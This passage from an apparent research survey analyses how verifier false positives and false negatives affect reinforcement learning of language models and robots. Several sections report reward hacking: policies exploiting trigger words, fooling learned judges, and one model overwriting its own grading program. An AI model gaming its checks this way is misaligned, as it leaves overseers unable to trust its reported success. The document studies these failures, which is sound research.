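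Here too, the compared verifiers discriminate equally well, as measured by J, but make different numbers of errors. Of 1,000 programs at the starting success rate, 128 are correct and 872 are wrong. The false-negative setting produces about 90 wrong verdicts, while the false-positive setting produces about 610, nearly seven times as many.

Rad and colleagues suggest that their formula for late training explains the result, but the formula predicts that false negatives slow progress more in that phase, which is the opposite. Their full equation does fit the direction of the result. At the starting success rate, it predicts that learning would be about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives in very large groups, or about 1.25 times as fast in the groups of eight they used.

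### Why 25 combinations do not settle the question

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with all 25 pairings of false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The best average unit-test score in each run ranged from 90.6% at the lower rates to 78.1% when both rates were 50%.

The researchers explain that swapping the false positive and false negative rates should make almost no difference in their design, because of how they added the errors. The score was 87.8% with 5% false negatives and 50% false positives, and 89.6% with the two rates swapped, but these scores don't allow a direct comparison of the two types of error.

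For each group of responses to the same problem, the program made two random decisions that applied to the whole group. One decided whether to turn every pass into a fail, and the other whether to turn every fail into a pass. If a is the false-negative rate and b is the false-positive rate, there are three possible outcomes:

- With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), neither change happens and the group trains the model normally.
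- With probability a × b, both changes happen. Every result is inverted, so every advantage changes sign.
- Otherwise, only one change happens. All the responses then have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group.

If one error rate is 5% and the other is 50%, 47.5% of groups are unchanged, 2.5% are inverted, and the model learns nothing from the remaining 50%. These figures are the same whether false positives or false negatives have the higher rate, and in both cases the average update is J times the error-free one.

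One small exception is that a response without a proper code block received a fixed penalty of −0.25, which the errors did not affect. A group with some of these responses could therefore still train the model to format its answers. This signal is also nearly the same when the rates are swapped.

The swapped pairs also act almost like repeat runs, since the design should produce practically no difference within a pair. The run with more false positives scored lower in six of the ten pairs, higher in three, and the same in one. The largest gap was 2.6 percentage points, in favour of the run with more false positives. Gaps of this size must therefore be ordinary variation between training runs. Plesner and colleagues ran nearly every combination only once, so a two-point difference in their grid is not evidence that either error is worse.

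### The same error rate can do different damage

In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues kept both error rates at 10% and varied which results were wrong together. Each problem had three unit tests, and the model wrote 16 responses per problem. An error could invert a single test result, all three results for one response, one test's results for all 16 responses, or every result for the problem. The table gives the average unit-test score at the end of training.

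| What each error inverted | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Every result in the group | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test for the whole group | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Every test for one response | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| One test for one response | 85.2% | 86.4% |

Errors that affected individual responses did more damage than errors shared by the group. All four types of error have the same effect on the average reward, but GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so an error in one response changes how it ranks against the others.

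Most of the settings with errors had only one or two runs, so the exact order of the rows is uncertain. Still, the pattern affects how far other results apply. Inverting 30% of groups lowered performance by only about two percentage points, but each of those errors applied to a whole group. A judge that makes mistakes about individual responses could do more harm at the same error rate.

Even group-wide errors do serious damage at high rates. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 40% of groups, the late-training score fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. At 50%, it fell to 35.5%, with very large differences between runs. At 40%, the chance that a single program passed all three tests fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the chance that at least one of 16 programs did so stayed at 89.4%. The model could apparently still solve as many problems, but less reliably.

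The researchers also tried GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's best score rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with error-free rewards and to 60.3% with rewards inverted in 30% of groups. They trained only one model per setting and used a variant of GRPO, so this is weak evidence that the tolerance extends beyond code.

### Two learned judges

Unlike random errors, a learned judge's errors can be exploited. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. They tried one judge with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and another with 4 billion. They used actual unit tests to measure the trained models' true performance.

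With the larger judge, the model's score rose from 48.7% before training to 86.9% at the end, close to the 88.4% it reached with error-free rewards. With the smaller judge, the score peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. This matches the pattern of reward hacking, although the researchers did not identify what the model had learned to exploit.

The smaller judge had slightly higher recall than the larger one, so missed successes probably don't explain its worse training outcome. False positives are a more likely explanation, because its precision was lower. But each judge was used in only one training run, and the weaker policy may have lowered its judge's precision. Plesner and colleagues therefore do not conclude that low precision caused the gap.

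*TinyV* (Xu et al., 2025) provides evidence that false negatives matter. A small language model rechecked mathematical answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected, and training improved. Most errors of such verifiers are false negatives, so removing them could help a lot. The experiment does not show whether removing the same number of false positives would have helped more.

### Success detectors in running robots

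Misjudging success can also cause problems after training. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots with two levels of control. A vision-language model plans the task and gives short instructions, and a second model moves the arms. A success detector determines when an instruction is complete and the planner should give the next one.

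The detector was itself a vision-language model, with access to the simulator's record of the scene to make it as accurate as possible. When Hu and colleagues made it less accurate, the robots still performed well with moderate error, but high error significantly reduced their success. The method for returning control to the planner made little difference on short tasks, probably because they needed few changes of instruction.

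These robots were carrying out tasks with fixed policies. A false positive could make the planner move on too soon, but it did not make the same mistake more likely next time. A robot that learns from the detector's output can learn to repeat whatever triggers the false positive, so an error rate that is acceptable during operation may not be acceptable during training.

### Where the claim holds

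The evidence that false positives are worse is strongest for game agents that explore well but seldom succeed. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, adding false positives to otherwise exact rewards severely slowed or stopped learning, while leaving out the extra rewards altogether did much less harm. Agents could also exploit the false rewards by learning to go to the places that produced them, whereas a missing reward gives them nothing comparable to pursue.

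For random errors under GRPO, the answer depends on how often the model succeeds. Compare a verifier whose only errors are false positives at rate f with one whose only errors are false negatives at the same rate. Both have J = 1 − f, so the one with the larger reward variance, σ², gives slower learning. With u as the share of correct responses, the difference in variance is

σ² with false positives − σ² with false negatives = f × (1 − f) × (1 − 2u).

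The difference is positive when fewer than half the responses are correct, meaning that false positives slow learning more, and negative above one half, where false negatives slow it more. This assumes equal false positive and false negative rates, very large groups, and errors that the policy cannot learn to cause. The result from Rad and colleagues is consistent with this, since their model never solved more than about a fifth of the validation problems. But it is one comparison with a small gap, and no experiment covered here tests whether false negatives become worse at high success rates.

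The evidence does not show that false positives are worse than false negatives in general. In the tests by Huang and colleagues and Rad and colleagues, the false-positive setting contained many more errors than the false-negative setting, so neither test shows that a single false positive does more harm than a single false negative. If an agent cannot find the goal without extra rewards, missing all of them can be just as disastrous as being misled by false ones. None of these experiments varies the two types of error separately for robots that are still learning.

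## When does a false positive change the end result as well as the speed?

Random errors slow training, but the policy still improves while J is positive. An exploitable false positive can change the final policy, because the agent can learn to produce whatever triggers the reward. More training may then make the policy worse.

### How errors change the ranking of policies

Under random errors, a policy that succeeds with probability u earns an average reward of FPR + J × u. If J is positive, a policy with a higher training reward always has a higher success rate. This can fail when errors depend on what the answer contains. For example, if a verifier accepts all correct answers and any answer containing the word "Certainly", a policy that is right 30% of the time and always uses the word earns an average reward of 1, while a policy that is right 60% of the time and never uses it earns 0.6.

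*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. By this definition, the "Certainly" verifier is hackable, and random errors with a positive J are not. Missing rewards can cause the same problem. In one of the paper's examples, a robot should clean three equally valuable rooms but earns a reward only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much.

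Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies as equal. Few learned reward models could meet that standard. But two reward functions count as hackable if any harmful change of policy exists, even if training never makes that change.

### An early result on corrupted rewards

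*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) showed how much damage a few wrong rewards can do in the worst case. In its model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. One example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. The shower gives the same false reward on every visit, so the error doesn't average out as random noise would.

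If every kind of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in every case. Suppose we replace each true reward r with 1 − r and adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for some other activity, such as baking cakes.

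Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that the agent can reach any state and stay there, that at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and that at most two states are corrupt. Even so, the agent can end up losing 1 − 1/n of reward per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The construction needs one false positive and one false negative, because the agent settles in a nearly worthless state that looks best while the truly best state looks worthless.

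An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do just as badly, because it cannot learn which states are corrupt. These are worst cases, with the errors placed where they mislead the agent most. The theorem does not establish how often real reward models make such errors.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a verifier to see which ones change the outcome. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked the answers, so the researchers always knew the true reward. They trained each model for 500 steps using a variant of GRPO with four responses per group.

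They describe three ways in which training can go wrong:

- **Delay:** true performance lags behind error-free training but ends at a similar level.
- **Plateau:** true performance rises, then levels off well below the error-free result.
- **Collapse:** true performance eventually falls, often close to zero.

The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums.

| Verifier error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
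|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false positives, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random false negatives, rate 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

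Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo was still 6 to 14 points behind when training stopped. The exploitable false positives caused both models to plateau or collapse. Three repeats with different random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

When the verifier accepted near misses, training plateaued because the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response in a group then earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. The policy had learned to write answers on which Youden's J was close to 0.

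The two trigger words had very different effects because the models learned a different way of answering with each one. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, which produced wrong answers. For the sum above, the "python" model answered −33.0534 instead of 79.637.

### Predicting the outcome from the trigger

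To measure whether a trigger goes with good or bad answers, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They calculate each response's advantage from the true reward, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. In one large group, this works out as

conditional advantage = (accuracy with the trigger − overall accuracy) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. Suppose 20% of all responses are correct, so σ is 0.4. A trigger whose responses are correct 30% of the time has a conditional advantage of 0.25. If only 12% of them are correct, it is −0.2.

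The researchers tested this on OLMo with 51 three-token phrases, training one model for each. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of the phrases show the range of outcomes.

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
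| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau, since the model learned them together with correct working. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how often the trigger appeared. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" appeared in answers that were about equally bad, but it was half as common, and the model learned to solve the sums without it.

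Frequency matters because training reinforces common behaviour more strongly, which gives a frequent trigger a head start.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding by multiplying conditional advantage by initial frequency. For the four phrases, from top to bottom, the products are 0.033, 0.011, −0.017 and −0.008. The most negative product coincided with collapse, the slightly negative one with no clear damage, and the positive ones with plateaus. The product is therefore a rough guide, but the final reward does not rise or fall steadily with it. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors without multiplying them.

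A verifier's error rate at the start of training is a worse guide. In another test, the researchers rewarded near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the accepted range. This lowered the starting false-positive rate, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. A likely reason is that one-sided rewards push the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

The same trigger can also affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did no harm. But it collapsed when the verifier accepted near misses, unless the permitted error was as small as 0.01%. The model could probably already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to improve it.

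### Triggers that work only some of the time

In the main experiments, a trigger always earned a reward. When Egashira and colleagues lowered the probability of that reward to 80%, the trigger word "python" delayed training substantially but no longer caused a full collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word, and training was only slightly slower than without errors. The plateaus caused by "Certainly" and by near misses also became milder as the probability fell.

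Gupta and Joshi explain the 50% result by saying that the trigger's conditional advantage is too low. This cannot be right under the original definition, which uses only true rewards, so it does not depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that when the trigger always works, a wrong answer with the trigger earns as much as a correct answer, so switching to correct answers would not increase the model's reward. When the trigger works 50% of the time, a wrong answer with it earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earns 1.

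Some features are also hard for a model to control. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. The effect was stronger for ranges near 300 tokens, the length that answers reach in error-free training anyway.

False negatives linked to a feature were less harmful, because the model could learn to avoid the feature. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at the sums. A model cannot adapt this way if the verifier rejects every answer to a class of questions.

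These experiments cover one arithmetic task with artificial errors. A real verifier may have several weaknesses at once, and some may depend on the question.

### When does the share of wrong rewards grow?

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a condition for when false positives take over. It divides responses into three groups: correct (all of which the verifier accepts), wrong but accepted, and rejected. Let a be the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, and let w be the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision.

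For each group of responses, one direction of change in the network's weights raises the log of the group's probability fastest. This direction is C for correct responses, W for wrong but accepted responses, and R for rejected responses. The derivation tracks z, the log of the ratio of wrong accepted responses to correct ones, which rises whenever w rises.

1. Training moves the weights along g, the direction that raises a fastest. The logarithm of a group's probability then changes at a rate equal to the dot product of its direction with g. The rate of change of z is therefore (W − C) · g.
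2. Accepting more means producing more of both kinds of accepted response, in proportion to their current shares. So g = a × [(1 − w)C + wW].
3. Probabilities add up to 1, so the same step must make rejected responses rarer. So g = −(1 − a)R.
4. Multiplying the first expression for g by (1 − a) and the second by a, then adding them, gives g = a(1 − a) × [(1 − w)C + wW − R].
5. Putting this into step 1 gives

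dz/dt = a(1 − a) × [(W − C) · (C − R) + w × ‖W − C‖²].

The wrong share grows exactly when the sum in square brackets is positive. Moya and colleagues call its first term correctness-to-hack leakage. The term is positive if the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favour wrong accepted responses over correct ones. Even learning from correct answers then pushes the wrong share up, whereas it pushes the share down if the term is negative.

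The second term, the hack bias, is never negative. Wrong responses contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the rewards, so as that share grows, the bias strengthens and increases the share further. This feedback loop can still weaken or reverse, because the three directions change as the network learns.

Moya and colleagues give an example with one response in each group and a separate score for each response. The leakage term is then −1 and the hack bias is 2w, so the wrong share, w, grows only if it is already above one half. If 10% of responses are correct and 20% are wrong but accepted, w is two-thirds and rises. If 20% are correct and 10% are wrong but accepted, w is one-third and falls.

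Under the same formula, the threshold for w depends on whether the wrong responses resemble each other. It rises from 1/2 for a single wrong accepted response to m/(m + 1) for m unrelated, equally likely ones. With sparse rewards, w starts very high, such as the 91% in the earlier example with one success in 1,000 attempts. That share would grow if a single behaviour earned all the false rewards, but it would shrink if 20 unrelated behaviours earned them equally, because the threshold would then be about 95%. These thresholds are only illustrative, since neural networks share weights between behaviours.

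A growing wrong share does not always mean that the policy is getting worse. The share of correct responses is a(1 − w), so it still rises if acceptance grows fast enough. It falls when

a × dw/dt > (1 − w) × da/dt.

In the three-response example, correct answers become more common when 10% of responses are correct and 20% are wrong but accepted. They become less common when 30% are correct and 60% are wrong but accepted, because few rejected responses remain and an accepted response can mostly become more common only if another accepted response becomes less common. An agent can therefore improve for a while before reward hacking becomes visible.

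Moya and colleagues saw this in a small simulated task. When the wrong share started at 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before GRPO, the model practised on a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The hints and the practice data made the false positive unusually easy to find.

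The theory assumes no false negatives, a fixed verifier and exact, infinitely small updates. It also describes growth only at the current policy, so it does not predict where training will end.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Learned reward models can have exploitable errors that nobody planted. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, the video model that produced no false positives in the bowl task described earlier. After training, the robot opened the middle drawer more often, but when it failed, it was more likely than before to open the upper drawer.

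| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's true record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer led to a wrong-drawer rate 9.2 percentage points higher (±3.8) than training on the true reward. The difference in success rate was smaller and less certain. Success still improved steadily, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the additional wrong-drawer failures.

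Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, slightly above the 0.61 it gave wrong-drawer failures. The average for all attempts was only 0.32 because most failed attempts barely moved a drawer and scored very low. Luo and colleagues argue that an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the attempts it competes with, and here both successes and wrong-drawer failures did.

For gentle training, their model gives the initial change in an outcome's share as proportional to

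current share × (average score of the outcome − average score of all attempts).

This comes to 0.172 × 0.32 = 0.055 for successes and 0.141 × 0.29 = 0.041 for wrong-drawer failures. The formula predicts about three extra wrong-drawer failures for every four extra successes. The measured increases were almost equal, which is reasonably close for a formula that ignores any new behaviour the robot learns.

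In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube nearby. It chose between the cubes by position, so a wrong stack replaced a right one. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in one position, whichever cube was there. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase only if the wrong cube was in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero with the cubes swapped. The flaw in the reward model therefore harmed the end result only when the wrong cube was in the favored position.

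Stronger training can make success fall instead of rise. In a more restricted version of the drawer task, training could choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that guided the arm. The sequences with the highest Robometer scores mostly led to the wrong drawer. One training method concentrated on them, and success fell in both of its runs.

The problem also appeared on a physical robot, although all the reinforcement learning took place in simulation. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on the true reward. The success rate rose in both cases. Each figure comes from 120 trials.

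### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some natural false positives inflate the reward without changing much else. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. Five runs earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and five others for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was the same.

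The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the stricter tests. But on new tasks, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, and the upper limit of the uncertainty range was 0.75. Zhang checked all 2,821 false rewards and found that nearly half had gone to programs that were actually wrong, so the false rewards were not all artifacts of the stricter tests.

In 11.9% of the groups where the original tests accepted anything, every accepted program was a false positive, so only false positives received positive advantages. Even so, the share of false positives did not grow during training. Zhang also found that the models wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training, and concludes that the tests mostly failed to correct existing mistakes.

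These errors shared no trigger that the model could reuse across tasks. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another. The growth condition suggests that such scattered errors have little influence on what the model learns, although Zhang did not test this explanation.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Training improved accuracy on new tasks by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a true difference of 0.75 points would be at least a quarter of the gain. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives, but one of these tests could easily have missed a modest rise. Training a larger model, or training for longer, might uncover a weakness that can be exploited across many tasks.

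### The pattern across 58 studies

Across the studies in their survey, Gupta and Joshi find that an error's pattern affects the outcome more than its frequency. Delays are typical of random errors, while plateaus and collapse are typical of false positives that the policy can trigger. Their examples of exploited verifiers include learned judges and programmed checks:

- One language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs had become "Thought Process:".
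- With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers.
- A model that could overwrite the program that graded its code did so in 99.9% of attempts, and its true success rate fell to 1.2%.

The time a policy takes to find a weakness varies widely. In one study in the survey, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The policy exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A short run can therefore end before the policy starts exploiting a weakness.

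The division between random and exploitable errors leaves out some cases. In one study, the answer key contained wrong answers that the model itself had produced. The policy could not choose which questions had wrong answers in the key, so it had no trigger to learn. Accuracy still fell, by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers in the key were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Random errors can also do more harm than expected from the J analysis. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards at random, even though J was 0.4.

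The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models larger than 32 billion parameters, and most used mathematics problems. Several important results rest on a single run, or on one policy paired with one judge. The survey found no training studies of agents that work through many steps with tools.

The reliance on Qwen matters because other models can respond differently. In one experiment, researchers first trained several models on examples that included a little reward hacking. Two Qwen models then began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all. But Llama was the model that collapsed under random errors, so results from Qwen could overstate the danger of reward hacking for other models and understate the danger of random errors.

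## Can a false positive speed learning up?

A false positive can speed learning up if it rewards behaviour that makes success more likely. This matters most in sparse-reward tasks. Results from language models are harder to interpret, because some models improve even when their rewards are random.

### The random-walk argument for sub-goals

Huang and colleagues use a random-walk argument to support sub-goals. In this argument, search time grows with the square of the distance between the network's starting weights and weights that solve the task, and rewards for sub-tasks split that distance into shorter segments.

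Suppose the distance is 10. A single random walk takes a time proportional to 10² = 100. Five legs of 2 take 5 × 2² = 20, a fifth as long. Five legs can't cut the time by more than a factor of five, and unequal legs cut it by less. For example, one leg of 6 and four legs of 1 take 36 + 4 = 40.

This arithmetic depends on where the rewarded behaviour lies, not on whether the reward is correct. If the instruction is "pick up the key" and a reward model rewards the agent for standing next to the key, that is a false positive, but a policy that walks up to the key is partway to one that picks it up. A false reward in the wrong direction slows learning. If it draws the policy 5 units away from the goal, the search still has 15 units to cover, and the total is 5² + 15² = 250 instead of 100.

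The random-walk assumption is doubtful. Under GRPO, the policy doesn't move if every response earns zero. An actor-critic agent does move, because its critic's estimates are noisy. But the square law gives the time to get a certain distance away in any direction, and reaching one particular region is much harder in a network with thousands of weights. The saving from sub-goals could therefore be larger than Huang and colleagues estimate. In Vastola and Rajan's model of a target-chasing agent, starting 4 units away took 46 times as long as starting 2 units away. Covering the 4 units in two stages of 2 would then take about 1/23 as long as covering them in one, rather than half as long, as expected for a random walk.

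A simpler argument for sub-goals doesn't rely on a random walk. Suppose an untrained DoorKey agent has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the key, then a 1 in 10 chance of opening the door, then a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the green square. If only reaching the square is rewarded, the agent takes 1,000 episodes on average to get its first reward. If each stage is rewarded, it takes about 10. Once the agent gets the key reliably, it takes about 10 more episodes to open the door for the first time, and once it opens the door reliably, about 10 more to reach the square. This total of 30 leaves out the episodes needed to learn each stage, but the saving can still be far more than threefold.

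### Errors that do little harm

Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall around mediocre outputs, but they also identify reward errors that barely affect training. One kind is a wrong reward that is still below the policy's average reward at the start of training. If that average is 0.3 and a failed response wrongly receives 0.2, the response's advantage is −0.1, so training makes it less likely. The average only rises during training, which makes the advantage more negative.

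This offers little protection when success is rare. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has an average reward of about 0.001, so almost any false reward exceeds that average. In pass-or-fail training, a false positive earns 1, which is never below the average.

The other harmless kind of error is a wrong reward for an output that the policy almost never produces. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error hardly changes the policy over a given length of training if the output is rare enough at the start. Longer training requires the output to be much rarer. In the simplest version of their model, each extra unit of training time divides the permitted starting probability by about 22,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use for long runs, in which the policy may eventually find a rare output that is wrongly rewarded.

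To test whether these distinctions matter in practice, the researchers trained four language models against 13 learned reward models. They first scored each reward model by how often it ranked the best answer highest. They also used a version of this score that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers earn less than the policy's average. The second score usually predicted better which reward model would produce the most improvement, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help. The researchers used another reward model in place of the true reward, so the results also depend on that model's accuracy.

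Shang and colleagues describe a beneficial error in which the reward model withholds reward from a middling output, and this keeps the policy from settling on it. If partial success should be rewarded, this error is a false negative. It shows that a missing reward can speed up learning, but not that a false positive can. If the designer wants only complete success, withholding the reward is correct, and rewarding the middling output would be the false positive.

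### When does partial credit help?

In Shang and colleagues' experiments with two constraints per prompt, giving half credit for meeting one constraint sometimes left the model stuck on the easier one and sometimes succeeded where an all-or-nothing reward failed. A calculation shows why both can happen. Suppose the model can learn each constraint separately and meets the easy one with probability a. Under half credit, meeting the hard constraint always adds 0.5 to the reward. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it adds 1 only when the response also meets the easy constraint, which averages to a.

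When a is 0.9, the all-or-nothing reward gives a stronger signal for the hard constraint than half credit does (0.9 compared with 0.5), but when a is 0.05, the half-credit signal is ten times as strong. These figures leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which favours the all-or-nothing reward when complete success is rare and groups are large. Partial credit helps more as the number of requirements grows. With ten requirements, each met half the time, only 1 response in 1,024 meets them all. The all-or-nothing signal for each requirement is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, while giving a tenth of a point per requirement produces a signal of 0.1.

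In this calculation, half credit never stops the model from learning the hard constraint. The model can get trapped when responses that meet only the easy constraint become more common at the expense of those that meet both. Partial credit is therefore riskiest when partly correct responses are already much more common than fully correct ones.

The size of the credit matters too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, trained models on random arithmetic problems whose answers often had many decimal places. A pass-or-fail reward almost never paid out and made training unstable, so they used a graded one:

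reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer that is off by 0.4 earns 0.80, one that is off by 1% earns 0.495 and one that is off by 10% earns 0.45. By a pass-or-fail standard, all three rewards are false positives.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, by contrast, training plateaued when any answer within 10% got full credit. This is probably because the graded reward always rises as answers get closer, while a flat reward stops training the model to get closer once its answers are within the accepted range. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differed. Wu and colleagues also measured progress with the graded reward, so their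 curves could reflect wrong answers getting closer as well as more answers being exactly right.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that wrong rewards can improve a language model almost as much as correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several reward rules. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 problems.

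| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin flip rewards half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so its Youden's J is 0. By Rad and colleagues' equation, the average update should be zero. Yet the model also improved when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, and stayed the same only when the chance was zero.

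Every reward under the wrong-label rule was a false positive. Shao and colleagues suggest the rule still helped because many wrong labels were close to the right answer. To earn a reward, the model also had to finish its working and state an answer that the program could read.

The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than the models. Rewards other than the one for correct answers changed scores there by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse under random rewards. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for Qwen's gains.

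### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues' explanation involves clipping, which typically limits the change in a token's probability to 20% in either direction. If the probability has already risen past the limit, clipping stops rewards from raising it further but still lets penalties lower it. Random rewards and penalties would otherwise cancel out, so blocking the rewards tends to lower the token's probability.

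This push does not affect very likely tokens. As Wu and colleagues point out, a token with a probability of 0.85 cannot exceed the limit, because its probability would have to rise above 1.02. A token with a probability of 0.5 exceeds the limit once it rises above 0.6. Clipping can therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most of the time, even if the rewards carry no information.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this increase alone would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the gain.

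Shao and colleagues also made models begin their answers with a sentence about using Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4% but cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for any answer containing the word "python", it used code in over 99% of its answers within 20 steps, and its accuracy rose.

Here, a false positive clearly sped learning up. The same trigger word had ruined the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, because those models' "python" answers contained made-up results. The positive conditional advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, (0.609 − 0.494) / 0.5 = 0.23, is consistent with this difference.

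The evidence for clipping is mixed. When Shao and colleagues turned it off, they saw no reliable gain over 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the same model's accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. In their measurements, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping part.

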